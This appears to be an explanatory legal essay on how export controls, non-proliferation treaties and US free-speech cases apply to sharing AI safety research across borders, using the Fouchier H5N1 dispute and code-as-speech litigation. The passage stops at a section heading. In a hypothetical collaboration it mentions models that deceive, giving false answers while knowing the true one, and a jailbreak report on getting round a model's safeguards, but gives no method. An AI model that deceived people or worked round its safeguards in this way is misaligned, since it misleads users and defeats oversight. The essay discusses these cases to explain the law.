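# Export controls, non-proliferation law and the sharing of sensitive AI knowledge across borders

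## What the law controls and how it reaches knowledge

An export control is a rule that requires government permission before certain goods, software or information go to a foreign country or a foreign person. The best-known controls apply to hardware, such as missile parts, uranium centrifuges and, since 2022, advanced chips for training AI models. The same rules cover knowledge, so an engineer who explains by telephone how to make a controlled part may need the same kind of permit as the factory that ships it. Non-proliferation law overlaps with export control but has a narrower aim. It consists of the treaties and national laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their delivery systems and the knowledge to make them.

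Export controls and non-proliferation law both matter to AI safety research, which studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers have good reason to share their work across borders, since a test that exposes a dangerous ability in one company's model may well expose it in another's. They can share much of this work without permission, but some of it requires permission, and intending to prevent harm does not by itself exempt them.

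### Why states control knowledge as well as goods

The old argument for controlling knowledge is that a ban on selling a machine achieves little if the buyer can get the drawings and build one. Customs officers can sometimes stop a machine at a port, or a government can demand its return, but nobody can recall a file that a recipient has already read and copied. A rule on sharing knowledge must therefore apply before the transfer to have any effect.

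For AI, the US government has given more specific reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the US controls on civilian technology with military uses, published a new rule on November 19, 2026. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the feared uses of advanced models include the development of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. That rule is mainly about chips and the computing power of overseas data centers. The worry carries over to know-how all the same, because a rival who cannot buy the chips might still profit from the finished model or from the method that produced it. (Anyone who opens the rule will meet an odd term. Following a presidential order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where it used to write "artificial intelligence".)

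The states that drafted the main international instruments also accepted the case for sharing knowledge. Article IV of the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives parties a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of scientific and technological information for peaceful nuclear energy. In Resolution 1540, the United Nations Security Council (2004) affirmed that measures against proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation in technology and that peaceful goals should not serve as a cover for proliferation, but the resolution offers no test for telling peaceful cooperation from such a cover.

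Controls on knowledge are also hard to enforce. Algorithms, training data and models are nearly always transferred electronically, and SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that national authorities have far more difficulty seeing these transfers than shipments of goods. They may need specialized audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. The system therefore relies heavily on senders to recognize their own obligations, and SIPRI warns that some companies and researchers might not realize they are exporters.

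### The treaty layer

International law forms the upper layer of rules and imposes duties on states. Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids a party to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless international safeguards (inspection and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency) apply to the material. The clause doesn't mention information, but the treaty's separate ban on assisting other states' weapons programs covers sharing knowledge.

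The biological and chemical weapons treaties reach knowledge in the same indirect way. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has 187 states parties, according to UNODA's *About the Biological Weapons Convention*. Its Article III, as reprinted by the National Academies Press, bars a party from assisting another state, a group of states or an international organization "in any way" to make or acquire biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, extends its ban to assisting "anyone", according to a checklist for legislators from the OPCW, which oversees that convention. Assistance "in any way" is broad enough to include teaching and advice.

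A scientist who gives such advice does not break the treaty, because the scientist is not a party to it. The treaties deal with this by requiring each state to legislate. Article IV of the biological convention requires each state to take any national measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the development and acquisition of the weapons. The chemical convention is more explicit. Its Article VII, as given in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *National Implementation Measures*, requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do, and to enact criminal law for this purpose. A researcher's duty, and the penalty for neglecting it, therefore come from domestic statutes or regulations.

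No article of the three treaties mentions AI. The nuclear treaty is older than the personal computer, and its members have not filled the gap since. At the most recent of their periodic review conferences, in 2026, they failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022, according to Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026).

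Resolution 1540 comes closer to an export control code. The Security Council adopted it on April 28, 2004, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind all member states. The resolution mainly concerns terrorists and other non-state actors. It requires every state to set up effective controls on exports, re-exports and goods in transit, to check end users, and to punish violations with criminal or civil penalties. These duties apply to "related materials", which the resolution defines to include technology as well as materials and equipment.

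The definition covers AI technology only if it meets two conditions. It must be usable for the design, development, production or use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. It must also fall under a relevant treaty or arrangement, or appear on a national control list, which is a government's list of items that need a license. Each government chooses which list to use, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) notes that neither the resolution nor the UN committee that oversees it requires a particular one. Two countries can therefore both comply fully and still disagree about whether a given piece of AI knowledge needs a license.

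What keeps national lists similar in practice is a set of informal clubs of supplier countries. There are four:

- the Wassenaar Arrangement, for conventional arms and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses);
- the Nuclear Suppliers Group;
- the Australia Group, for chemical and biological items;
- the Missile Technology Control Regime.

Wassenaar succeeded a Cold War body called COCOM, through which the United States and its allies restricted strategic exports until 1994. Members of these groups agree on lists unanimously (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*), and each government then has to write them into its own law.

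That last step takes time. The groups agreed a round of changes in 2025, but the European Commission updated the EU's dual-use list to match only in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Britain announced its version in October, in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). Mr. Sanctions' repost of the updated notice, *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), records that the government laid the regulations before Parliament on November 3, with a planned start date of December 1. A year or more is a long time in AI. Allen and Goldston judge the multilateral system too inflexible and too slow for the controls that the United States has wanted to place on China, and the United States at first imposed its AI chip controls alone.

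The groups have not settled how their standards apply to AI either. SIPRI finds that how they apply to algorithms, training data and models is open to interpretation, and that many states are unsure how to proceed domestically. After years of discussion, no international agreement has specified which military uses of AI are dangerous enough to warrant especially strict export controls.

### The national layer

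The rules that a researcher can actually break are national. In the United States three sets of them matter most.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, ordinary commercial items and some less sensitive military ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Nearly all civilian AI research that is subject to US export controls falls under the EAR.

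The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control weapons and other military items. The regulations also cover technical data, such as the design documents for a weapon, and defense services, which include training or helping a foreigner to build or use one. ITAR would not normally cover a safety evaluation of a general-purpose chatbot, but it might cover an evaluation of a model built to guide missiles.

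Nuclear knowledge has its own rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers information on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fissile material. This information is secret from the start, whoever produced it, until the government declassifies it. Separate Energy Department rules, known as Part 810, govern unclassified help to foreign nuclear programs. AI researchers rarely encounter either set of rules until they test whether a model can answer questions about building a bomb.

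Britain controls exports through the Export Control Order 2008 and a dual-use regulation it kept from its time in the EU. The EU has its own dual-use regulation, which applies across its member states. China has an export control law and a regulation on dual-use items, which under Chinese law include services as well as goods and technologies, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026). A project with partners in three countries may have to comply with the export controls of all three.

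### The terms that decide cases

In export law, "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product such as a phone, while the phone itself is a "commodity". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* covers this information in any form, including conversation, drawings, formulas, manuals and whatever a visitor can learn by looking at a machine. The regulations use "item" as the umbrella word for commodities, software and technology.

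Controlled technology is a much smaller category. Under the General Technology Note, a short provision of the US control list (reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*), the controls apply to technology "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. In BIS's example of what "required" means, the list covers a product that runs at 400 megahertz or above. A manufacturer has three techniques, A, B and C, which together get the product to 399 megahertz, and two more, D and E, which take it past 400. Only D and E are "required", because they take the product over the threshold. A, B and C are not controlled, even though they are just as necessary to make the product.

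This way of thinking suits a chip with a clock speed better than it suits AI research, where one idea may improve a hundred systems and nobody can say in advance which threshold it will help to cross. The definition also covers only knowledge tied to a listed item. If no list entry describes a kind of model, knowledge of how to build that model falls outside the definition, however sensitive it may seem.

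The Commerce Control List, the US dual-use list, has ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion systems. Each category has five groups, lettered A to E: equipment, testing and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) that shows its category and group. In 9E610, for instance, the 9 stands for propulsion systems, space vehicles and related equipment, and the E for technology; the entry covers know-how specific to making certain military aircraft. The E entries are a starting point for finding out what knowledge the United States controls. Software, in group D, has a separate legal definition, and SIPRI observes that AI models, algorithms and training data might count as either software or technology.

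BIS defines "dual-use" items as those with both commercial and military or proliferation applications, but notes that people also use the term informally for everything subject to the EAR. Because the EAR also cover purely commercial items, purely civilian research can still fall under the regulations.

A license is the government's permission for a particular export or other regulated activity. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations for exports that would otherwise need a license and that meet stated conditions. An exporter has to apply for a license and wait for a decision, but can use an exception once its conditions are met.

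### The order of questions

Someone who wants to send knowledge abroad can work through the law in six steps.

1. Is the information exempt? Published information generally is, and so is fundamental research, meaning research whose results the researchers intend to publish and which nobody has restricted for proprietary or security reasons. In the United States the constitutional protection of speech also bears on this step.
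2. If it is not exempt, does a control list cover it?
3. Does an export take place? Emailing a file to London plainly is one. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California can be one too, which lawyers call a deemed export.
4. Who will receive it, and for what use? Information on no list may still need a license because of the recipient or the purpose.
5. What does the other country's law say?
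6. If the transfer needs permission, how does the sender get it?

Following this order saves work, because a paper that is already public usually needs no further analysis, and nobody needs to draft a license application for something that no rule covers. But people who read the law quickly tend to miss that an item may still need a license after a "no" at the second step, because weapons-related uses can trigger a license requirement for almost any item, listed or not.

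### Three partners and six things to share

Suppose a US company that builds advanced AI models, a British government institute that tests such models and a university in Beijing want to work together on safety. They have six things to exchange.

1. A published paper on detecting deception in models, that is, on recognizing when a model gives a false answer although its internal workings carry the true one.
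2. Unpublished test results for a model that the company has not released. They would help the partners to prepare for its risks, and they would also tell a competitor how far the company has got.
3. A report of a flaw in a model's safeguards, with the steps that make the model comply with requests it should refuse. A developer needs those steps to repair the flaw, and an attacker could use the same ones.
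4. Test questions on pathogens, written by expert biologists to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The questions, and still more the answer key, may contain some of the knowledge that the test is there to guard.
5. A model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, without the company's consent and with its safeguards stripped out.
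6. A training method that makes models both safer and more capable, so that the sender cannot hand over the safety gain without the gain in performance.

Only the pathogen questions plainly touch the subject matter of the weapons treaties. For the rest, the answer depends almost entirely on national law.

The British institute and the Beijing university are both "foreign persons" under the EAR, a term that includes any agency of a foreign government and any organization neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there. Britain's position as an ally matters later, when the destination determines whether a transfer needs a license and how hard one is to get. When the partners send things back to the company, the institute has to look first to British law and the university to Chinese law.

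## Whether the information is exempt as published work or open research

The first step can end the inquiry, because published information and the results of open research fall outside the EAR. Nobody needs a license under those rules to send them to London or Beijing. The exemption depends on whether the researchers are free to publish and, except for classified information, hardly at all on how dangerous the content is. A company can therefore post a finding on its website without a license, yet may need one to email the same finding, while it is still unpublished, to a single foreign institute.

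### What counts as published

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, which appears in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, unclassified technology or software is published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on sharing it further. Making it available through a library, at an open conference, by a subscription that anyone can buy or on a public web page is enough. The section also lets an author send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organizers or researchers doing fundamental research, as long as the author intends it to become public if accepted. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an older set of answers, research intended for publication qualifies whether or not a journal accepts it.

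The current text, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, has two exceptions. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, and so do files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a firearm. Neither affects ordinary AI research, but the firearms exception is a precedent for controlling a type of file even after it is published.

Smaller exclusions cover patents, material taught in university catalog courses, some work on technical standards, and non-proprietary descriptions of systems. Information that does not meet the legal definition of technology is also outside the EAR, published or not.

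### Fundamental research and the 1985 directive

The exemption for research goes back to a Cold War dispute. In the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was profiting from open American science, and some wanted to extend export controls further into university laboratories. In September 1985, the Reagan administration responded with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which set the policy that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control of federally funded research, the government was to classify it. This left little room for research that was unclassified but still restricted. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory still refers its researchers to the directive for the definition of fundamental research.

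BIS wrote the idea into section 734.8 of the EAR, which defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology or software that arises from such research, and that the researchers intend to publish, is not subject to the EAR. The research may be basic or applied, and companies may conduct it. BIS has confirmed that the exemption also covers collaborations with partners on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organizations to which many exports need a license, as long as the collaboration stays within fundamental research.

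The ITAR, which cover military technical data, exempt less. They exempt information in the "public domain", meaning information that is published and generally available through bookstores, libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States and similar channels, or that the responsible government agency has approved for public release. According to University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, fundamental research qualifies only at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, and unpublished results may need an agency's approval first. Company laboratories therefore cannot use the fundamental research exemption.

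### How a project loses the exemption

Suppose a university team in California studies deception in models. The team includes two foreign students and has a grant from an AI company. At the start, it is free to publish everything, and its drafts are as exempt as its finished papers.

The company then asks to read each paper before it goes out. The exemption still applies if the company only checks that the paper does not reveal proprietary information it supplied, or if the check protects patent rights and causes no more than a temporary delay. Once the team agrees to let the company veto publication, it is no longer free to publish, and the results come under the EAR even if the company never uses its veto.

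If the researchers themselves decide to keep a method proprietary because it is worth selling, that method becomes subject to the EAR, while the rest of their work stays exempt.

Limiting who may take part in the research has a similar effect. LBNL tells its staff that they lose the exclusion if they accept citizenship-based restrictions on the research team. A note in the EAR on government-funded research gives a restriction on foreign participants as one example of a "specific national security control". The results of research under such controls qualify for the exclusion only when the team has satisfied all of them and is free to publish. A university administrator who, as a precaution, accepts a clause excluding foreign students may therefore bring the project under export controls.

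The exemption for open research covers the results of the research, but not controlled technology that someone releases to the team so that it can do the research. If a company lends the team the weights of an unreleased model, or explains in confidence how it trained the model, the eventual paper may be exempt, but the loan and the explanation are not.

Results qualify for the exemption again once all the restrictions on them have expired or the sponsor has lifted them. Without the exemption, the information is "subject to the EAR", but the team does not necessarily need a license. The remaining steps determine whether a particular transfer requires one.

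### Safety work inside AI companies

Much of the safety research at AI companies does not count as fundamental research, for ordinary commercial reasons. The researchers study unreleased models, their results show what those models can do and sometimes how the company built them, and the employer decides what may be released, which amounts to a sponsor's veto. The EAR used to have a separate paragraph on corporate research, which can still be read in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). It treated such research as fundamental "at such time and to the extent that" the researchers were free to publish without restriction or delay for proprietary reasons. BIS has since replaced that paragraph, but the general definition has much the same effect.

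A decision to publish thus changes the status of only the information that will be published. Suppose a company has kept a method for monitoring its models secret for a year and now decides to publish it in full. If its researchers really are free to publish it, they can send the draft to the British institute for comment before the paper appears. Any code and training data left out of the paper remain subject to the EAR. Results qualify only once the restrictions on publishing them have been lifted, so a decision made in June would not exempt an email that shared the method in March.

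### Openly released weights

Some companies publish model weights. Section 734.7 covers both technology and software, so it applies to weights even though lawyers may disagree about which they are. Weights that anyone can download and pass on are published, so they are no longer subject to the EAR. The closest official analogy is in BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, which gives free apps posted online as a common example of publicly available items. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which is now defunct, controlled the weights of closed models but not those released openly.

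To be exempt as published, the weights must be free of restrictions on further dissemination. A license that only requires users to credit the developer should meet this condition, but one that forbids them to pass the weights on should not. It is doubtful whether the weights qualify if the developer vets every applicant before a download. Releasing the weights does not exempt the unpublished training method or the staff's private advice on adapting the model. It also does not permit Americans to help a foreign weapons program, because the EAR control that activity separately from the information used.

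The EU's exemption has a similar effect. SIPRI notes that software and technology "in the public domain" are generally exempt. The EU definition requires that there be no restrictions on further dissemination, and copyright alone does not count as one. China has proposed its own exemption for technology already public through open-source releases.

### Europe's test for unpublished work

The American and European rules differ more on research that has not yet been published. The EU exempts "basic scientific research" as well as information in the public domain. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, gives the definition as experimental or theoretical work done principally to acquire new knowledge of fundamental principles, and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. Britain has the same two exemptions.

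An American researcher therefore has to show that they are free to publish the work, while a European one has to show that the work had no particular practical purpose. The European test is awkward for AI safety, since most of its researchers are trying to make some system safer, which is clearly a practical aim. The EU rules also have no express counterpart to the American clause that treats a manuscript on its way to a journal as already published.

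### The Fouchier case

A court considered the European exemptions in a case about a paper on bird flu. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. A ferret's airways resemble a human's, and about half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the work, and Fouchier wrote it up for *Science*, an American journal.

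The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended in December 2011 that the paper appear without the details that would let others repeat the experiment. It recommended the same for a similar paper by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin. Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to cut their papers. The redacted papers no longer shared the research in full, so US and Dutch export controls took effect, according to CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for communicating Kawaoka's results and a 12 to 6 vote for communicating Fouchier's. The United States lifted its restrictions, but the Dutch government did not.

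The government's legal argument was that highly pathogenic bird flu viruses were on the EU's control list, that the list also covered technology for them, and that emailing the manuscript to *Science* would export that technology from the EU. According to van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, the government also had a practical reason: the American debate had taken it by surprise, and officials saw an export license as the only instrument they had.

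Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export license, "as we are convinced we do not need one", CIDRAP News reported in *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. The maximum penalty was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. He applied under protest after the government met experts in The Hague on April 23, 2012. He had the license by April 27, and *Science* published the paper in June.

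The medical center then went to court to overturn the requirement. On September 20, 2013, the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that non-proliferation was a priority of the EU regulation and that judges should read the exemptions narrowly. Fouchier's lawyer argued that the methods were well known and hence in the public domain. The court replied that the study went beyond known methods by identifying the genetic changes that mattered, and that *Science*'s willingness to publish it was a sign of novelty. It also found that making the virus airborne was a practical goal, so the work was not basic research. The court added that researchers could not decide themselves whether their work was basic research, because this would compromise the state's duties under Resolution 1540.

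Fouchier objected that hundreds of papers a year across the EU would now need permits. He also pointed out that the ruling did not apply to his planned work on H7N9, a newer bird flu, because that virus was not on the list (CIDRAP News, *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, 2013).

In the summer of 2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the judgment without deciding whether the work was basic research. (Accounts of the ruling give dates from June 18 to July 15.) The court reasoned that the medical center had no injury to remedy, because it had asked for a license and received one, so the district court should not have taken the case. In Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2015), a record of answers to the Dutch lower house, ministers maintained that the ruling left the export control system intact and that researchers must check before publishing whether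 they need a license.

So the only judgment on the merits has no legal force, but the practice it approved continues. Nobody knows whether a court would again call such work applied. Van der Bruggen, in an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), thought that a paper in a Dutch journal should formally need no license, but might need one because the journal's website has readers everywhere. Neither court addressed this problem, which also arises with conference talks. A scientist who wants an answer would have to sue either before applying for a license or after being refused one. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a permanent commission to advise researchers on such matters, but the government turned it down.

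### Telling everyone or telling one

The H5N1 episode is also the best evidence that the rules can push people towards publication. The board had originally wanted to publish an outline and give the full details only to the health officials and scientists who needed them. The journals would consider redaction only if those people could get the details, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), and by March 2012 US officials had still not found a secure way to share them. One member, Michael Imperiale, told *Nature* that this was a major factor in the board's reversal, and that export controls might have restricted selective sharing anyway. Left to choose between full publication and none, the board recommended publishing a paper that a third of its voting members thought could be directly misused.

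There are good reasons for a rule that favors publication. When researchers publish, anyone can check the work, and defenders learn of a danger at the same time as attackers. A private transfer gives one foreign recipient an advantage over everybody else, which is what export controls exist to regulate. The rule also spares officials from judging the content of every paper, and the country's constitution makes it hard to forbid publication anyway. The government can still classify truly sensitive material. Burns (2012), an export lawyer who sees export controls on information as a slippery slope, would rely on classification alone.

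Classification is mainly a tool for the government's own secrets and for research it pays for. It is of little use when a private company discovers a way around its model's safeguards. The company can publish the discovery without a license, which is the most harmful thing it could do with it, but may need permission to tell a few competent people abroad, which is the most careful. The 2018 paper *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, on horsepox virus, objects that unpublished American research would need a license even for conversations with people abroad, and that the controls would have kept the H5N1 data from foreign health agencies. This is too broad as a general statement, because information can be subject to the EAR and still need no license, and researchers who intend to publish can show their drafts to foreigners. The objection holds for findings that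 nobody ought to publish and that need a license because of a list entry, a destination or an end use. There are probably few of these, but they include some that a foreign safety institute would most want to see.

Enemark proposes a "permit for targeted export", under which a government would approve a list of named recipients for findings too risky to publish. The idea fits AI safety rather well, except that the government would also have to share the findings with every member of the Biological Weapons Convention, to avoid suspicion of a secret program. Findings shared with more than 180 governments would hardly be secret.

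### The six items

For the company, the British institute and the Beijing university, the first step gives these results.

1. The published paper on deception is exempt in the United States and Europe, whoever receives it. A private tutorial that goes beyond the paper is not covered by its publication.
2. The unpublished test results are not exempt while the company keeps them confidential. If it commits itself to publishing them in full, it has a good argument for sharing them early. Bare scores may not be "technology" at all, since nobody can build anything with them.
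3. The report of the safeguard flaw is probably not exempt while the company holds back the steps. The EAR tolerate a temporary delay to protect patents, but have no matching allowance for a delay to repair a flaw. Once the company has made the repair and is free to publish, the report can qualify.
4. The pathogen questions fail because their authors keep them secret. Taking each fact from the open literature helps, but the Haarlem court's reasoning suggests that a selection which adds something new may not count as public.
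5. Secret weights are not exempt, and openly released weights are. No exemption covers weights that the company sends to the institute alone and does not mean to publish.
6. The training method is exempt in the United States if the company publishes it, however much it improves performance. Kept as a trade secret, it is not exempt, and in Europe its practical aim would count against it until publication.

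## How far free speech protects the discussion of technology

The exemptions for published work and open research are regulations that BIS wrote and can rewrite. It has already narrowed them for files for making guns and for some encryption software. Neither BIS nor Congress can change the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and a court can refuse to enforce a licensing rule that violates it. Congress has also exempted most BIS decisions from the usual lawsuits over whether an agency acted reasonably, so a constitutional claim is one of the few ways to challenge them in court.

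The right to free speech is harder to rely on than an exemption, because no text spells out what it covers. Lawyers must infer that from a handful of cases, several of which ended before any court decided the main point.

A *prior restraint* is an order or license requirement that stops speech in advance. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and an export license requirement looks like one whenever the export consists of words. *Intermediate scrutiny* is the test for a law that burdens speech but aims at something other than its message. The government must show that the law serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than it needs to, and the government often succeeds.

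### Advice to a foreign firm

In the 1970s the ITAR, the rules for military items, required a license before anyone disclosed technical data to a foreigner in almost any setting. The president's science adviser asked the Justice Department what this meant for research on cryptography. In May 1978 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* that the scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. It thought the State Department might save the scheme by setting clearer standards for refusing a license and adopting a procedure that required the government to justify each refusal promptly in court. Such opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind judges.

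The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered the arms rules the same year in *United States v. Edler Industries*. Edler, an American aerospace firm, had agreed to give a French company data and technical help with a tape-wrapping process. The State Department refused a license, but the firm went ahead anyway. Judge Ely recorded that the firm was fined $25,000 and that Vernon Edler received a suspended two-year term with ten weekends in custody.

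The Ninth Circuit held that the government may require a license for this kind of help, because helping a foreign enterprise obtain military equipment and know-how is conduct. But it ordered a new trial and read the regulations narrowly, as covering only data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the arms list. If the data also had peaceful uses, the regulations applied only if the exporter knew or had reason to know that the recipient intended the prohibited use.

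Researchers should be careful about relying on that last condition. It is a reading of the arms rules of the time, and the government's lawyers soon questioned whether the Constitution requires it. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) pointed out that a foreign firm's intentions can change once it has the capacity to make a weapon. The Ninth Circuit has since upheld the arms export law itself. *United States v. Mak* (2012) found the law substantially related to an important government interest and affirmed the conviction of a man who had tried to export technical data to China. The jury had to find that the documents were not in the public domain.

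The 1981 opinion is still the clearest official account of where the line falls. The government may require a license from someone who agrees to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use a technology, and probably from someone who hands out technical data to promote a sale. It generally may not require one from a speaker who has no connection with any foreign enterprise and merely has reason to believe that a listener might take the information abroad. The lawyers' examples were a university lecturer and an engineer who discusses theory with foreign friends at home. They allowed an exception for a grave and immediate threat to national security. A later Justice Department memo records that they reached a similar conclusion about proposed Commerce Department rules, so the argument extends to civilian technology too. (A university post does not by itself put anyone in the lecturer's position,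 as the conviction of the plasma researcher John Roth shows.)

### The hydrogen bomb article

Restricted Data is secret from the start, a rule lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine. The doctrine applies even to a private citizen who works out a weapon design from library books.

The US government tested the limits of this protection in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. An editor sent the draft to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. When the magazine refused, the government sued, arguing that even facts from public sources could become secret once combined.

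In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) granted a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until trial, to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The judge found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry, but thought it might let a medium-sized country move faster. He granted the injunction because wrongly letting the magazine publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which he considered worse than infringing cherished rights by wrongly silencing it.

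The case never went to trial. The government dropped it after other newspapers published the information, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so the born secret doctrine rests on an untested statute and one judge's provisional order.

The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear data, so an AI company that finds a dangerous flaw in its own model has not created Restricted Data unless the flaw makes the model produce nuclear weapons information. But in United States v. Progressive (1979), Judge Warren added that the danger would have justified an injunction even without a statute. The Federation of American Scientists had told him that genetic engineering might one day raise the same conflict. If a court ever blocks publication of a finding about AI, it will probably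 rely on similar reasoning, and the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

### Source code

In the 1990s the US government controlled encryption software as a sensitive export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm, but the State Department refused permission for both his paper and his source code (the program as a programmer writes it). In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 in his favor. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel gave no view on object code, the machine-language version that a computer runs.

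The ruling has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The rehearing never took place, and by early 2000 the government had relaxed its encryption rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the appeals court for his region held that the First Amendment protects source code. This ruling stands, but the court did not decide whether the export rules were valid. It sent the case back for a judge to apply intermediate scrutiny.

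In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court applied that test to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that programmers communicate with one another through code, including object code, but upheld a ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted what the code could make a computer do. The slogan that grew out of these cases, "code is speech", is therefore a poor guide to whether someone may publish a particular program.

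### Expert advice to banned groups

The Supreme Court has never ruled on an export license for technical speech. It came closest in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned the federal ban on giving "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign terrorist organizations. An American human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a banned armed group, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations.

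The Court agreed that this was speech and that the ban applied to it because of its content, so it used a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny. It still upheld the ban, six to three. The majority said that even peaceful skills could free an armed group's resources for violence and lend the group legitimacy, and it deferred to Congress and the executive on national security. The dissenters thought the government had not shown how lessons in petitioning the United Nations would lead to terrorism.

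Unlike most of the cases here, this one reached the merits, but the holding has limits. The ban covers only speech coordinated with a banned group or made under its direction, not independent advocacy. Advice is covered only if it also imparts a specific skill or draws on specialized knowledge. The government would have a weaker case for restricting advice to a university in Beijing, which is not a terrorist organization. Still, the ruling weakens the argument that a peaceful purpose, such as making AI safer, is a constitutional defense.

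### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, has been in litigation for more than a decade over computer files for 3D-printed guns. In 2013 the State Department told it to take the files offline because it considered posting them an export under the ITAR. The company sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the rules while the case went on, holding that the public interest in national security outweighed the company's interest in publishing. The majority declined to say who would win on the First Amendment, and one judge dissented. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the State Department settled in 2018 before any court ruled on whether the ITAR could constitutionally cover the files.

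New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute such files to residents without a manufacturer's license, and the company sued again. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the Third Circuit appeals court unanimously held that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not code that is purely functional. The challenger has to show that the specific use of the code being restricted communicates ideas. Judges should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what, if anything, the code conveys.

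The *Junger* court had compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate. Krause rejected the comparison because a score has no purely functional use and code often does. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or did, and it had declined a chance to amend the complaint. The court therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech, or whether New Jersey may ban them if they are.

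Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, and the docket showed no decision as of December 2 (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). If the justices take the case, their ruling could matter as much for model weights as for guns.

### Sanctions and the editing of papers

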